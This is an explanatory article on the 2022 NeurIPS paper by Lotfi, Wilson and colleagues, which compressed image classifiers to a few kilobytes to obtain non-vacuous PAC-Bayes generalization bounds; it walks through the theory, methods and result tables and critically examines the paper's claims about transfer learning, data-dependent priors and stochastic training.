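# PAC-Bayes Compression Bounds and Why Neural Networks Generalize: The 2022 Paper from Andrew Gordon Wilson's Group

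## What does a generalization bound promise, and why does compression tighten it?

*PAC-Bayes Compression Bounds So Tight That They Can Explain Generalization* is a paper that Sanae Lotfi, Marc Finzi, Sanyam Kapoor, Andres Potapczynski, Micah Goldblum and Andrew Gordon Wilson of New York University presented at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS in 2022. It is about image classifiers, neural networks that label pictures as, for example, "cat" or "truck". The authors compressed trained classifiers, in one case to less than half a kilobyte, and used the compressed size to compute a guaranteed upper limit on the share of new images each one gets wrong.

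A generalization bound relates a model's training error to its true error. The training error is the share of training examples the model gets wrong, which anyone with the data can count. The true error is the expected share of errors on new examples from the same source, which nobody can observe directly. The bound guarantees that, with a chosen probability such as 95%, the true error is below a number computed from the training data. If that number is 100% or more, the bound is vacuous.

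### The memorization puzzle

Neural networks often have many more weights (adjustable numbers) than training examples, yet they can still perform well on new data. This contradicts the statistical intuition that such a model will fit the accidents of its training set and fail on anything new. *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (Zhang, Bengio and colleagues, 2016) gives an example from CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes with 50,000 training images. One standard network had about 1.65 million weights, or 33 per training image. Even without data augmentation and weight decay, two common safeguards against overfitting, it labelled every training image correctly and got 85.75% of unseen test images right.

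Then they replaced all the training labels with random ones and trained again with the same settings. The network again reached 100% accuracy on the training set, but it scored 9.78% on test images, about the same as guessing among ten classes. So the same architecture and training procedure reached zero training error both times, but the true error was around 14% with the real labels and 90% with the random ones. A larger network learned 95.2% of the random labels on ImageNet, a set of about 1.2 million photographs in 1,000 categories.

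Classical learning theory bounds the gap between true and training error using the richness of the whole class of models an architecture can express. The VC dimension is the largest number of examples that the class can label in every possible way. Dziugaite and Roy (2017) note in *Computing Nonvacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep (Stochastic) Neural Networks* that for neural networks it is typically at least as large as the number of weights. The resulting bound is therefore vacuous until the examples outnumber the weights. Rademacher complexity measures how well the best model in the class can match coin-flip labels. If the class can match them perfectly, its complexity is near 1, the maximum, and the bound adds twice the complexity to the training error.

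None of this contradicts the classical theorems. Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026) point out in *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* that the theorems guarantee good generalization for classes of low capacity, and that a class without the guarantee may still generalize well. But the network that learned real labels and the one that memorized random ones belong to the same class, so a measure of the whole class cannot distinguish them. A useful bound has to depend on the particular model that training found.

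Practitioners can estimate the true error without a theorem by counting mistakes on held-out images. Arora, Ge and colleagues (2018) concede this in *Stronger generalization bounds for deep nets via a compression approach*, but they pursue a bound because it may also help identify the measurable properties that make a trained network generalize.

### The theorem, step by step

If someone fixes a single model before looking at the training data, its training error is an average over n independent trials. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about such averages, the probability that the true error exceeds the training error by t or more is at most e^(−2nt²). With 60,000 examples, the true error is less than about half a percentage point above the training error with 95% probability.

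This reasoning fails for a trained model, because training picked it for doing well on those very examples. Alquier (2021), in *User-friendly introduction to PAC-Bayes bounds*, sets out the usual repair. Suppose that training must choose from a list of M models, complete before the data arrive. The chance that at least one of them looks misleadingly good is no more than M times the limit for a single model. That step is the union bound. Setting M·e^(−2nt²) equal to δ, the probability of failure that one is willing to accept, and solving for t gives the finite-hypothesis bound. With probability at least 1 − δ, for all M models at once:

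true error ≤ training error + √((ln M + ln 1/δ) / 2n)

The statement covers every model on the list, so it holds for whichever one training selects, by any method. The bound depends on the number of models, M, only through its logarithm. For a list of a million models, with 60,000 examples and δ = 0.05, the gap is at most 1.2 percentage points.

The union bound as used here splits the allowance δ into equal shares, one per model. Unequal shares work just as well. Let the prior P(h) be a weighting of the possible models that adds up to no more than 1 and that does not depend on the data, and give model h the share P(h)·δ. Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, prints the short proof:

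1. For each model h, choose the margin t(h) so that e^(−2n·t(h)²) = P(h)·δ.
2. By Hoeffding's inequality, the chance that the true error of h exceeds its training error by t(h) or more is at most P(h)·δ.
3. Add these chances over all models. The sum is at most δ, so with probability at least 1 − δ no model exceeds its margin.

Solving the first line for t(h) gives

true error ≤ training error + √((ln 1/P(h) + ln 1/δ) / 2n)

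The bound now depends on how much weight the prior gave to the model that training produced, rather than on the number of models. The list of models can even be infinite, as long as it can be enumerated.

Although the term "prior" comes from Bayesian statistics, where it means a belief about which hypotheses are true, the theorem requires no such belief. McAllester (2013), in *A PAC-Bayesian Tutorial with A Dropout Bound*, stresses that the theorem assumes no relationship between the prior and the process that generates the examples. If the prior is badly chosen, the bound is loose but still valid.

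PAC-Bayes bounds (PAC stands for "probably approximately correct") extend the idea from one model to a posterior Q, a distribution over models chosen after training. In place of ln 1/P(h) they have the KL divergence of Q from P, which is the average of ln(Q(h)/P(h)) over models drawn from Q. It is zero when the two distributions coincide and grows as Q concentrates on models to which P gave little weight. The version that Lotfi and colleagues present as an introduction reads, for errors averaged over Q:

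true error ≤ training error + √((KL(Q‖P) + ln(n/δ) + 2) / (2n − 1))

If Q puts all its probability on one model h, the KL divergence is ln 1/P(h), and the bound reduces to the earlier one with slightly worse constants. *How Tight Can PAC-Bayes be in the Small Data Regime?* (2021) shows that, for a closely related form of the bound, the loss in tightness is small, a term of ln(2√n)/n. Spreading Q over many equally good models can lower the KL divergence, since it no longer matters which of them one draws. If the prior is spread continuously over real-valued weights, Q must be spread out to some extent, because any single point has zero prior probability and hence an infinite divergence. Compression avoids this requirement by allowing each weight only finitely many values.

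### From prior weight to compressed size

Any compression scheme for models defines a prior over them, and any prior defines a compression scheme. Suppose a code assigns each model h a string of b bits, and no string in the code is the beginning of another. Then the weights 2^(−b) add up to at most 1 and form a valid prior, in which each additional bit halves a model's weight. Encoding each model as the shortest program that produces it gives the universal prior, P(h) = 2^(−K(h))/Z, where K(h) is the length of that program in bits, called the model's Kolmogorov complexity, and Z is a constant no greater than 1 that makes the weights sum to 1.

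No algorithm can compute K(h) in general. This does little harm, because any working compression gives an upper limit, and an overestimate only loosens the bound. Lotfi and colleagues use

ln 1/P(h) ≤ K(h)·ln 2 ≤ l(h)·ln 2 + 2 ln l(h)

where l(h) is the compressed size in bits and the last term pays for marking where the string ends. Whatever the two sides of the code can agree on before seeing the data costs nothing: the network's architecture, the random seed for its starting weights, the decoding program.

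Suppose a model makes no training errors on 60,000 images and δ is 0.05. If 1,000 bits are enough to describe the model, the square-root bound limits the gap to about 7.6 percentage points. If the description is instead a million 32-bit weights, the same formula gives 1,360 percentage points. The table leaves out the few extra bits needed for the end marker.

| Compressed size | Square-root bound on true error | Tighter bound on true error |
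|---|---|---|
| 1,000 bits | 7.6% | 1.2% |
| 8,000 bits (1 kilobyte) | 21.5% | 8.8% |
| 50,000 bits | 53.7% | 43.9% |
| 173,000 bits (about 22 kilobytes) | 100% | 86% |
| 32 million bits | 1,360% | 100% |

The last column comes from a less convenient form of the theorem. *Dimension-Free PAC-Bayes Generalization for Deep Neural Networks via Dirichlet Processes* (2026) states this form, which bounds the KL divergence between two biased coins. One coin's probability of heads is the training error, and the other's is the true error. The square-root formula is a simplification of this bound, and it is crude when the training error is close to zero, as it usually is for neural networks. The 2022 paper uses a related form due to Olivier Catoni, which also improves on the square-root formula when the KL divergence between the posterior and the prior is large relative to n.

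Compression helps because the gap depends on the ratio of compressed size to number of examples, not on the number of weights. In the square-root form, cutting the compressed size to a quarter roughly halves the gap. But crude compression raises the model's training error, and the bound is the sum of that error and the gap.

A model's compressed size depends on the agreed language. As Sterkenburg and colleagues observe, a model that is short in one encoding can be long in another. Wilson answers that a program translating between two languages takes kilobytes at most, which is tiny compared with datasets that can run to terabytes. This answer is weaker for the small image datasets used in this literature. With 60,000 examples, one kilobyte by itself adds 21.5 percentage points to the square-root bound.

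### What the guarantee assumes

The prior must not depend on the data used to compute the bound. Otherwise, one could train a network, then assign it all of the prior's probability, and "prove" a generalization gap of half a percentage point for any network, including one that had memorized random labels.

Training examples and new examples must also be independent draws from the same distribution. A bound computed on centred, scanned digits applies to new digits from the same scanning process, but not to photographs of house numbers or digits from writers with different habits. The 95% means that the bound fails for at most one in twenty random draws of the training set.

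### Where things stood before 2022

For two decades these formulas gave vacuous bounds for networks of realistic size, until Dziugaite and Roy obtained a non-vacuous one in 2017. They used MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, with 55,000 training images grouped into two classes, 0 to 4 and 5 to 9. Their prior was a bell-shaped distribution around the network's random starting weights. Their posterior was another around the trained weights, with a separate width for each weight, and they adjusted the centres and widths by gradient descent to minimize the bound. For a network with 471,000 weights, the bound was 16.1%, with a KL divergence of 5,144, or about 7,400 bits. The best known upper limit on the same network's VC dimension was 26 million. After training on random labels, the KL divergence was 201,131 and the bound was vacuous.

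The guarantee covers only a network whose weights receive fresh random noise at every use. The bound was also loose by a factor of five, since the ordinary method of counting mistakes on held-out images gave a limit of about 3%. But it was the first bound to establish any generalization for a trained network with more weights than examples.

Arora and colleagues turned to compression the following year. They observed that noise added at one layer of a trained network shrinks as it passes through later layers. A layer's weights can therefore be replaced with a simpler approximation, because later layers dampen its error too. If the result has q adjustable numbers with r possible values each, there are r^q possible networks, and the finite-hypothesis bound applies with ln M = q ln r. They also allowed a "helper string" fixed before training, such as the random starting weights, so that only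 the difference from it needs encoding. Lotfi and colleagues build on the same device. Arora and colleagues state that their guarantee covers the compressed network, not the original. Their bounds improved on earlier ones by orders of magnitude but were still vacuous.

Zhou, Veitch and colleagues (2018), in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds at the ImageNet Scale*, obtained usable error bounds with off-the-shelf compression. On full ten-class MNIST, they started from LeNet-5, an early image network with 431,000 weights, and pruned it by setting all but 1.5% of the weights to zero. They then quantized the remaining weights, restricting them to 16 allowed values. After an adjustment for the network's tolerance of noise, its effective size was 6.23 kilobytes and the error bound was 46%. On ImageNet, a pruned and quantized MobileNet, a network designed for phones, had an effective size of 350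 kilobytes and an error bound of 96.5%. Guessing among 1,000 categories is wrong 99.9% of the time, so even this bound shows that the network learned something, but it guarantees only 3.5% accuracy, compared with about 60% measured on validation images. They estimated that a sharp bound on ImageNet would need a network that compresses to about 30 kilobytes while classifying 90% of the training images correctly.

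## How did the paper compress networks, and how tight were its bounds?

Only a network's compressed size matters for the generalization bound, so Lotfi and colleagues could choose a compression method that saves no computing time. They trained a few thousand coordinates that determine the network's weights, rather than training every weight directly. They then rounded the coordinates to a handful of values and stored them in an efficient code. For CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs in ten classes, the compressed network took up 1.2 kilobytes.

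### Training in a random subspace

Let θ be the list of all D weights in a network. Ordinary training adjusts every one of them. Lotfi and colleagues instead fix the random starting weights θ0 and a random matrix P with D rows and d columns, where d is much smaller than D, and write

θ = θ0 + Pw

Training changes only w, a list of d numbers. Each number in w moves all the weights in the direction of one column of P. The random seed is enough to regenerate θ0 and P, so neither adds to the compressed size.

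Li and colleagues introduced this construction in 2018 to measure a task's difficulty by the smallest subspace dimension d at which a network can still fit its training data. Harder tasks need more coordinates. The construction suits a bound because d can be as small as the task allows. The best bounds in the 2022 paper use 1,000 coordinates for MNIST, 3,500 for CIFAR-10 and 10,000 for CIFAR-100, a version of CIFAR-10 with 100 classes.

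The obstacle is the size of P. The CIFAR-10 network has nine convolutional layers and a final classification layer, with about 63,000 weights in total. A full random matrix for 3,500 coordinates would have 220 million entries, and every training step would have to multiply by it. This soon becomes impractical for networks with millions of weights.

Lotfi and colleagues therefore build P as a Kronecker product, a large matrix that consists of every entry of one small matrix times every entry of another. Each small matrix has about √D rows and √d columns. For the CIFAR-10 network that is 251 by 59, so the two together hold about 30,000 random numbers. The computer never has to write out the large matrix. It arranges w as a 59-by-59 grid and multiplies the grid by one small matrix on each side, which produces a 251-by-251 grid of changes to the weights. This takes about 4.6 million multiplications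 instead of 220 million. (The paper gives the cost as proportional to √(dD), which is too low, since the result alone has D entries.)

The shortcut barely reduces accuracy. Gradient descent works best when the columns of P are nearly perpendicular and equally long, so that a step in any direction in w produces a step of about the same size in θ. Random Kronecker products come close to this, and get closer as D grows. In a test with a 34-layer network on CIFAR-10, Kronecker, sparse and full random matrices performed almost identically at each subspace dimension.

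Many image networks contain batch normalization layers, which rescale and shift each channel of features by learned amounts. These amounts are few, but they strongly affect what the network does. A further projection, called FiLM (feature-wise linear modulation), lets w change only these amounts and the final classification layer. FiLM alone cannot fit the data from a random start, but the sum of the FiLM and Kronecker projections, divided by √2, outperforms either one alone. Lotfi and colleagues use this sum when they train from scratch.

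### Rounding the coordinates

At 32 bits each, 3,500 coordinates would take 112,000 bits, and the square-root bound would allow a gap of 88 percentage points on CIFAR-10. Quantization replaces each coordinate with the nearest of L permitted values, called levels. The CIFAR-10 network uses seven. Training also adjusts the levels, so they need not be evenly spaced. They start either at equal intervals or, as for CIFAR-10, at the centres of clusters that the k-means algorithm finds among the coordinates.

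A small change in a coordinate usually leaves its rounded value the same, so the true gradient is zero almost everywhere and gradient descent would stall. The straight-through estimator avoids this by ignoring the rounding when it computes gradients. The network still makes its predictions with the rounded values, but the estimator passes the gradient for each rounded value unchanged to both the unrounded coordinate and the level it was rounded to. A level that 500 coordinates share receives the sum of their 500 gradients.

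For most datasets, Lotfi and colleagues train w at full precision for 500 passes over the data, then for 30 more passes with rounding switched on. During those last passes, the coordinates can move between levels, and the network can recover some of the accuracy lost to rounding.

### Counting the bits

The rounded coordinates form a string of d symbols from an alphabet of L. Arithmetic coding stores such a string compactly by spending fewer bits on common symbols than on rare ones. Unlike simpler codes, it can spend a fraction of a bit on a symbol. If p_k is the share of coordinates at level k, the average cost per coordinate is very close to the entropy H(p) = −Σ p_k log2 p_k. The decoder also needs the value of each level, at 16 bits, and the number of coordinates that use it, at log2 d bits. Up to rounding, the total is

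compressed size ≤ d·H(p) + L·(16 + log2 d) + 2 bits

For CIFAR-10 the last two terms come to 7 × (16 + 12) + 2 = 198 bits, so the coordinates account for nearly all of the compressed size. Seven equally common levels have an entropy of 2.81 bits per coordinate, so the coordinates take up at most 9,826 bits. The reported size of 1.2 kilobytes is about 9,830 bits (the paper counts 8,192 bits to the kilobyte), so the network must use its seven levels fairly evenly. Arithmetic coding therefore saves only about a tenth over a plain three-bit code, and most of the compression comes from the small number of coordinates and levels.

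The credit for noise tolerance that saved Zhou and colleagues 1.9 kilobytes on MNIST relies on every quantized weight taking the same number of bits, which is not true under arithmetic coding. Lotfi and colleagues therefore do without it, and their guarantee covers a single fixed network instead of one whose weights receive fresh noise at every use.

Lotfi and colleagues tried several subspace dimensions, numbers of levels, learning rates for the rounding stage and starting positions for the levels, and kept the combination with the best bound. Because they chose it after seeing the data, the prior has to cover all the candidates. If there are H combinations, fixed in advance, naming one also adds log2 H bits to the compressed size. They had 18 dimensions, 5 numbers of levels, 4 learning rates and 2 starting methods, or 720 combinations, which adds less than 10 bits. On CIFAR-10 this widens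 the gap by about a hundredth of a percentage point. The 720 combinations don't include the choice of architecture, although they compared several. Strictly, that choice should add bits too, but choosing among 64 architectures would add only six.

*Bound to Disagree* (2026) still uses the group's combination of subspace training, quantization and arithmetic coding to compress small add-on modules for pretrained networks.

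### From size to guarantee

The last step combines the compressed size with the training error of the rounded network. Lotfi and colleagues use Catoni's bound, which holds for every λ greater than 1, so one may pick the λ that gives the lowest value:

true error ≤ (1 − e^(−γx)) / (1 − e^(−γ)), where γ = λ/n and

x = training error + (α/λ)·[KL + ln(1/δ) + 2 ln(ln(α²λ)/ln α)]

For a single network, the compressed size limits the KL term as before. α is a constant greater than 1, fixed in advance, and the last term accounts for choosing λ after seeing the data.

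The supplement to the 2022 paper omits the minus signs from the exponents in the first line. Zhou and colleagues, who use the same bound, include them. The calculations must have included them too, because without them a large enough λ would push the "bound" towards zero for practically any network.

The advantage over the square-root form is clearest for a network with no training errors. As λ grows, the bound then approaches 1 − e^(−α·KL/n), which is roughly KL/n when that ratio is small. Halving the compressed size halves this bound but shrinks the square-root bound by only 29%. The difference arises because a network's error rate varies much less from one sample to the next if it errs on 1% of images than if it errs on half of them, while the square-root form always allows for the most variation. Picard-Weibel, Clerico and colleagues (2025) note the same effect for ordinary test sets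 in *How good is PAC-Bayes at explaining generalisation?*, where the margin of uncertainty shrinks in proportion to 1/n when the test error is almost zero, and to 1/√n in general. Pérez-Ortiz, Rivasplata and colleagues (2020), in *Tighter Risk Certificates for Neural Networks*, trace part of the looseness of earlier neural-network bounds to an approximation that is poor when errors are rare.

On MNIST, the compressed network takes up 0.38 kilobytes, or about 3,110 bits, and there are 60,000 training images. With these numbers, the square-root form gives a gap of 13.4 percentage points, which alone is more than the reported bound of 11.6% on the total error. The reported bound implies that the compressed network gets about 4% of its training images wrong, so the square-root form would have given a bound of about 17%.

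On CIFAR-10 the choice of formula makes little difference. With 9,830 bits and 50,000 images, the square-root gap is

√((9,830 × 0.693 + 3.0) / 100,000) ≈ 0.26

or 26 percentage points. The reported bound is 58.2%, which leaves just under a third for the training error. At error rates between a third and 60% the worst case is close to the real one, and the two formulas nearly agree.

### The results

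The table gives bounds for networks trained from scratch, computed with data-independent priors at 95% confidence. FashionMNIST contains small pictures of clothing, and SVHN contains photographs of house numbers. When Lotfi and colleagues repeated the calculation ten times, the bounds varied by about half a percentage point.

| Dataset | Compressed size | Bound on true error | Earlier best | Method behind the earlier best |
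|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.38 KB | 11.6% | 21.7% | Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues |
| FashionMNIST | 0.8 KB | 32.8% | 46.5% | the same, run by Lotfi and colleagues |
| SVHN | 1.3 KB | 36.1% | none listed | |
| CIFAR-10 | 1.2 KB | 58.2% | 89.9% | Pérez-Ortiz method, run by Lotfi and colleagues |
| CIFAR-100 | 4.1 KB | 94.6% | 100% | Pérez-Ortiz method, run by Lotfi and colleagues |
| ImageNet | 46.3 KB | 93.5% | 96.5% | Zhou and colleagues |

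For ImageNet, the paper's text gives a bound of 94.1% instead of 93.5%. Either figure is a weak guarantee, though still better than guessing. Working backwards again gives a training error of about 70% for the compressed ImageNet network. Zhou and colleagues' network had a training error of 35%, but it was more than seven times as large.

The MNIST improvement also comes mainly from the network's smaller compressed size. Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues trained a distribution over weights directly to minimize a PAC-Bayes bound. Their best network with a data-independent prior had a training error of 5.4%, close to the compressed network's roughly 4%, but its KL divergence was equivalent to about 9,000 bits, nearly three times the compressed network's size.

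Lotfi and colleagues describe their bounds on FashionMNIST, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 as the first non-vacuous ones without data-dependent priors. But their own comparison table also lists bounds below 100% from earlier methods. The Pérez-Ortiz method gives 49.1% on FashionMNIST (46.5% in a later table) and 90.0% on CIFAR-10, and the Zhou method gives 91.6% on FashionMNIST. The CIFAR-10 figure is only as good as the error rate of random guessing among ten classes. Lotfi and colleagues say they computed the Pérez-Ortiz figures on the additional datasets themselves, so they may well have been the first to publish any such bound, even though an existing method could already produce one for two of the three datasets. Their claim does hold for CIFAR-100, where the earlier methods gave 100%.

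### Subspace training against pruning

To find out how much the subspace contributes, Lotfi and colleagues replaced it with pruning and kept the quantization and the arithmetic coding.

| Dataset | Size with subspace | Bound with subspace | Size with pruning | Bound with pruning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.4 KB | 11.6% | 6.5 KB | 47.9% |
| FashionMNIST | 0.8 KB | 32.8% | 3.5 KB | 54.9% |
| SVHN | 1.3 KB | 36.1% | 4.3 KB | 74.4% |
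| CIFAR-10 | 1.2 KB | 58.2% | 57.8 KB | 100% |
| CIFAR-100 | 4.1 KB | 94.6% | 50.7 KB | 99.9% |

On MNIST, pruning gives almost the same size and bound as Zhou and colleagues reported four years earlier, so the better rounding and coding cannot explain the progress since then. On CIFAR-10, the pruned network's bound is vacuous. Lotfi and colleagues could remove only 52.1% of the weights before accuracy fell sharply, compared with 98.8% on MNIST. The pruned network takes up nearly three times as much space as a list of the labels for all 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images, which fits into 20.3 kilobytes. The subspace network takes up about a seventeenth as much space as that list.

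### How far the bounds are from measured error

All these bounds are far above the error rates that networks achieve in practice. With ordinary training, Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues measured a test error of 0.9% on MNIST and between 14% and 19% on CIFAR-10, depending on the network. The corresponding bounds are 11.6% for MNIST and 58.2% for CIFAR-10.

On CIFAR-10, two things contribute about equally to the distance. The compressed network gets nearly a third of its training images wrong, which is already well above the test error of a good uncompressed network. The theorem then adds 26 points to allow for higher error on new images. Reducing one part tends to increase the other, because using more coordinates or levels would lower the training error but lengthen the code.

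Zhang and Louis (2025), in *Position*, separated the two parts by repeating the CIFAR-10 calculation with 3,500 coordinates on training sets of different sizes. The rounded network's training error was large and rose towards the test error as the number of images grew. The KL divergence hardly changed because, once d and L are fixed, the length formula caps the compressed size regardless of the number of images. Quadrupling the number of images would reduce a 1.2-kilobyte network's gap from 26 points to 13, but its bound could still not fall below its training error.

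## What do the bounds say about transfer learning, structured data and training?

Lotfi and colleagues got a much better bound for CIFAR-10, at about the same compressed size, by starting from a network already trained on other images instead of from random weights.

### Transfer learning

For transfer learning, Lotfi and colleagues replace the random starting weights θ0 in θ = θ0 + Pw with the weights of a network trained on another dataset, and attach a random final layer for the new classes. They then encode only w, the change from the pretrained network. The pretrained weights add no bits to the encoding because they are fixed before anyone looks at the new task's training images.

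| New task | Pretrained on | Size from scratch | Size with transfer | Bound from scratch | Bound with transfer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | SVHN | 0.4 KB | 0.4 KB | 11.6% | 9.0% |
| FashionMNIST | CIFAR-10 | 0.8 KB | 0.9 KB | 32.8% | 28.2% |
| SVHN | ImageNet | 1.3 KB | 1.4 KB | 36.1% | 29.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | ImageNet | 1.2 KB | 1.0 KB | 58.2% | 35.1% |
| CIFAR-100 | ImageNet | 4.1 KB | 2.8 KB | 94.6% | 81.3% |

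Lotfi and colleagues attribute the gains from transfer learning to a smaller KL divergence between prior and posterior. But the compressed size fell substantially only on CIFAR-100, and in two rows it rose slightly. Working backwards from the sizes and bounds for CIFAR-10 gives training errors of about 32% from scratch and 14% with transfer. If this inference is right, about 18 of the 23 points of improvement in the bound come from a better fit at a similar size. This is compatible with the KL explanation, because a good starting point allows a better fit for a given code length, and optimizing the bound can turn that into either a shorter code or fewer training errors.

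The ImageNet rows also change the architecture, so they don't isolate the effect of pretraining. The best from-scratch bounds for SVHN, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 come from the small ten-layer convolutional network, while the pretrained network is EfficientNet-B0, which is much larger. The MNIST and FashionMNIST rows keep the architecture fixed, and their bounds fall by only 2.6 and 4.6 points.

Transfer learning can also tighten bounds that aren't based on compression. When Lotfi and colleagues applied the same kind of transfer to the Pérez-Ortiz method, its CIFAR-10 bound fell from 89.9% to 54.2%.

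The bounds don't prove that transfer learning improves generalization, because the network trained from scratch, with a bound of 58.2%, could still have a true error below 35.1%. Lotfi and colleagues call their result a theoretical certification that transfer learning can improve generalization, which is too strong if it means such a proof. The bounds also cover only the fine-tuning. They don't limit what the network learned from ImageNet or explain why the pretrained network is a useful starting point for CIFAR-10. If the two tasks had little in common, a network that fits the new one might need a long description relative to the pretrained one, which would worsen the bound. Lotfi and colleagues suggest this as an explanation of negative transfer, where pretraining does harm.

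### Priors built from the training set

The same substitution works with a single dataset. One can train a network on part of the training set, use it as θ0, and compute the bound on the remaining images. This is a data-dependent prior, and it is valid because the prior does not depend on the images used for the bound. The results look far better than those with data-independent priors:

| Dataset | Share of training set used for the prior | Bound | Bound with data-independent prior |
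|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 50% | 1.4% | 11.6% |
| FashionMNIST | 80% | 10.1% | 32.8% |
| SVHN | 50% | 8.7% | 36.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | 80% | 16.6% | 58.2% |
| CIFAR-100 | 80% | 44.4% | 94.6% |
| ImageNet | 50% | 40.9% | 93.5% |

In all six cases, the best subspace dimension was zero. For CIFAR-10, this means that Lotfi and colleagues trained a network in the ordinary way on 40,000 images and then left it alone. There was no change to encode, so the KL term contained only the cost of naming the dimension, at most ln D for a network with D weights. With m held-out images, the bound becomes

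true error ≤ error on held-out images + √((ln(Dm/δ) + 2) / (2m − 1))

For a million weights and 10,000 held-out images, the margin is about 3.7 percentage points. This is practically the same as counting mistakes on a validation set, and it would work equally well for a decision tree or a person labelling the pictures.

Lotfi and colleagues note that, for their own best bounds, all the learning took place while they were building the prior, where the theorem does not constrain it, and that they did not measure how compressible that network was. They also found that a simple validation check on a network trained on part of the data gives guarantees at least as good as earlier data-dependent PAC-Bayes bounds. They therefore argue that the looser data-independent bounds are better for explaining generalization, because they cover all of training. The transfer bounds fall between these two kinds.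 Fine-tuning on CIFAR-10 moved the network along 3,000 coordinates, and the bound does account for that movement.

In 2025, Wilson, a co-author of the 2022 paper, cited the 16.6% figure as an example of how "surprisingly tight" such bounds can be, without mentioning that it relies on a data-dependent prior. The bound is valid, but by the 2022 paper's own argument it explains nothing about learning. The corresponding bound without a data-dependent prior, which is the relevant one for explanation, is 58.2%.

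### Structure in images and labels

If compression explains generalization, networks should be harder to compress when they fit a dataset whose regularities have been destroyed. Lotfi and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10 with two networks of about 500,000 weights each. One was a convolutional neural network (CNN), which applies the same small filters at every position in the image. The other was a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which receives the image as a list of 3,072 numbers and has no built-in information about which pixels are neighbours. The researchers used seven quantization levels throughout and computed bounds at a range of subspace dimensions.

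On normal images, the CNN was more compressible than the MLP and had better bounds, in line with its better performance in practice. Shuffling the pixels made the CNN much less compressible, because its filters rely on neighbouring pixels belonging together, and its bounds became worse than the MLP's. The MLP's bounds hardly changed, as one would expect if every image undergoes the same rearrangement, since pixel order makes no difference to an MLP. Shuffling the labels instead made every bound for both networks 100%, whatever the subspace dimension.

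A better compression method could not have rescued the bounds for shuffled labels. Lotfi and colleagues prove this by counting, for labels drawn uniformly at random:

1. A list of 50,000 labels from ten classes takes 50,000 × log2 10 bits to write down, which is about 166,000 bits, or 20.3 kilobytes. Call this length b.
2. There are fewer than 2^(b−c+1) programs of at most b − c bits, and each produces at most one list. So at most a share 2^(1−c) of all possible lists can be shortened by c bits or more. For c = 21, that is about one in a million.
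3. A network that labels every training image correctly is a description of the labels, because anyone who has the images can run the network and read off its answers. If it makes mistakes, the description also needs some extra bits to correct them.
4. A network that fits random labels perfectly therefore almost certainly takes up about 166,000 bits or more.

With 50,000 images, the square-root bound for a network that fits shuffled labels is at least 107%. Catoni's tighter bound is at least 1 − e^(−KL/n), which here is 1 − e^(−ln 10), or 90%. This is the error rate of guessing among ten classes, and no valid bound could be lower, since no network can predict random labels better than chance. In practice, the networks that fit the shuffled labels took up more space than the labels, so the computed bounds were vacuous.

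The best network, together with the bits needed to correct its predictions, describes all 50,000 real CIFAR-10 labels in 8.6 kilobytes. By the counting argument, the probability that random labels could be compressed this much is below 2^(−95,000). The compressed size therefore shows, without any test images, that CIFAR-10 has learnable structure.

Another experiment tested the effect of building rotational symmetry into a network. In a rotation-equivariant network, turning the input image turns the internal features in a corresponding way, so the network need not learn each orientation separately. Lotfi and colleagues compared one with eight built-in rotations and 1.451 million weights to an ordinary network of the same type with 1.447 million. On 12,000 rotated MNIST digits, the equivariant network was more compressible and had better bounds, a difference that the number of weights cannot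 explain. On ordinary upright MNIST, which lacks this symmetry, the advantage disappeared.

These comparisons are evidence that compressed size responds to the right features of the data. They don't show how much each change affects the true error, because a worse bound may only mean that the compression method missed a short description of the network. Lotfi and colleagues claim only that compressible networks generalize, not that incompressible ones fail to.

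### Does training need randomness?

Stochastic gradient descent computes each step from a small random batch of training images, which makes every step slightly noisy. Many researchers have suspected that this noise steers training towards networks that generalize well. Full-batch training removes it by computing each step from the entire training set. Lotfi and colleagues computed bounds for both:

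| Dataset and network | Bound, small batches | Best bound, full batch | Range of full-batch bounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, LeNet-5 | 11.6% | 11.2% | 11.2–12.5% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 74.7% | 75.3% | 75.3–77.8% |
| CIFAR-10, ten-layer ConvNet | 58.2% | 61.4% | 61.4–65.8% |

The ranges come from trying several strengths of weight decay. Lotfi and colleagues found a similar result for transfer from SVHN to MNIST. They conclude from both results that the biases of stochastic training may help but are "not at all necessary for understanding why neural networks generalize well".

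The bounds show that training without batch noise can find compressible networks with low enough training error to achieve them. They can't show that full-batch and small-batch training generalize equally well, because two networks with true errors of 5% and 15% could both have bounds of 75%. In a comparison that appears only in the supplement, the ConvNet, which gives the best CIFAR-10 bound, has a 3.2-point difference in favour of small batches, well beyond the half-point variation between repeated runs. The full-batch runs also differed in taking 3,000 passes over the data instead of 500 and in limiting the size of each gradient.

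Measured accuracy is more direct evidence. In *Stochastic Training is Not Necessary for Generalization*, Geiping, Goldblum and colleagues (2021) trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with all 50,000 images in each batch and reached 95.68% validation accuracy, comparable to a strong stochastic baseline. Both runs used random data augmentation, but accuracy stayed above 95% even with no randomness in training. To reach these accuracies, they needed longer training, strict limits on gradient size and an explicit penalty that imitates the effect of batch noise. So networks can generalize well without batch noise, but at least in these experiments, other changes to training had to replace its effect.

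Wilson goes further and argues that the optimizer matters little, because weight settings that fit the data and generalize well vastly outnumber those that fit the data and generalize badly. An experiment by Chiang and colleagues supports this. They used "guess and check", which draws random weights until a network fits the training data, and the resulting networks generalized about as well as trained ones.

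In *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, Peleg and Hein (2024) trace that result to a poor choice of starting weights, which made stochastic gradient descent stall early. They fitted 2,000 small networks to 16 MNIST images of the digits 0 and 7. With the original starting weights, average test accuracy was 83.6% for gradient descent and 82.8% for guess and check. With standard starting weights, gradient descent reached 96.3%, while guess and check did not improve. Making the networks wider also helped gradient descent but made little difference to guess and check. Guess and check is so slow that these experiments can use only a handful of training images, so the results may not carry over to full datasets.

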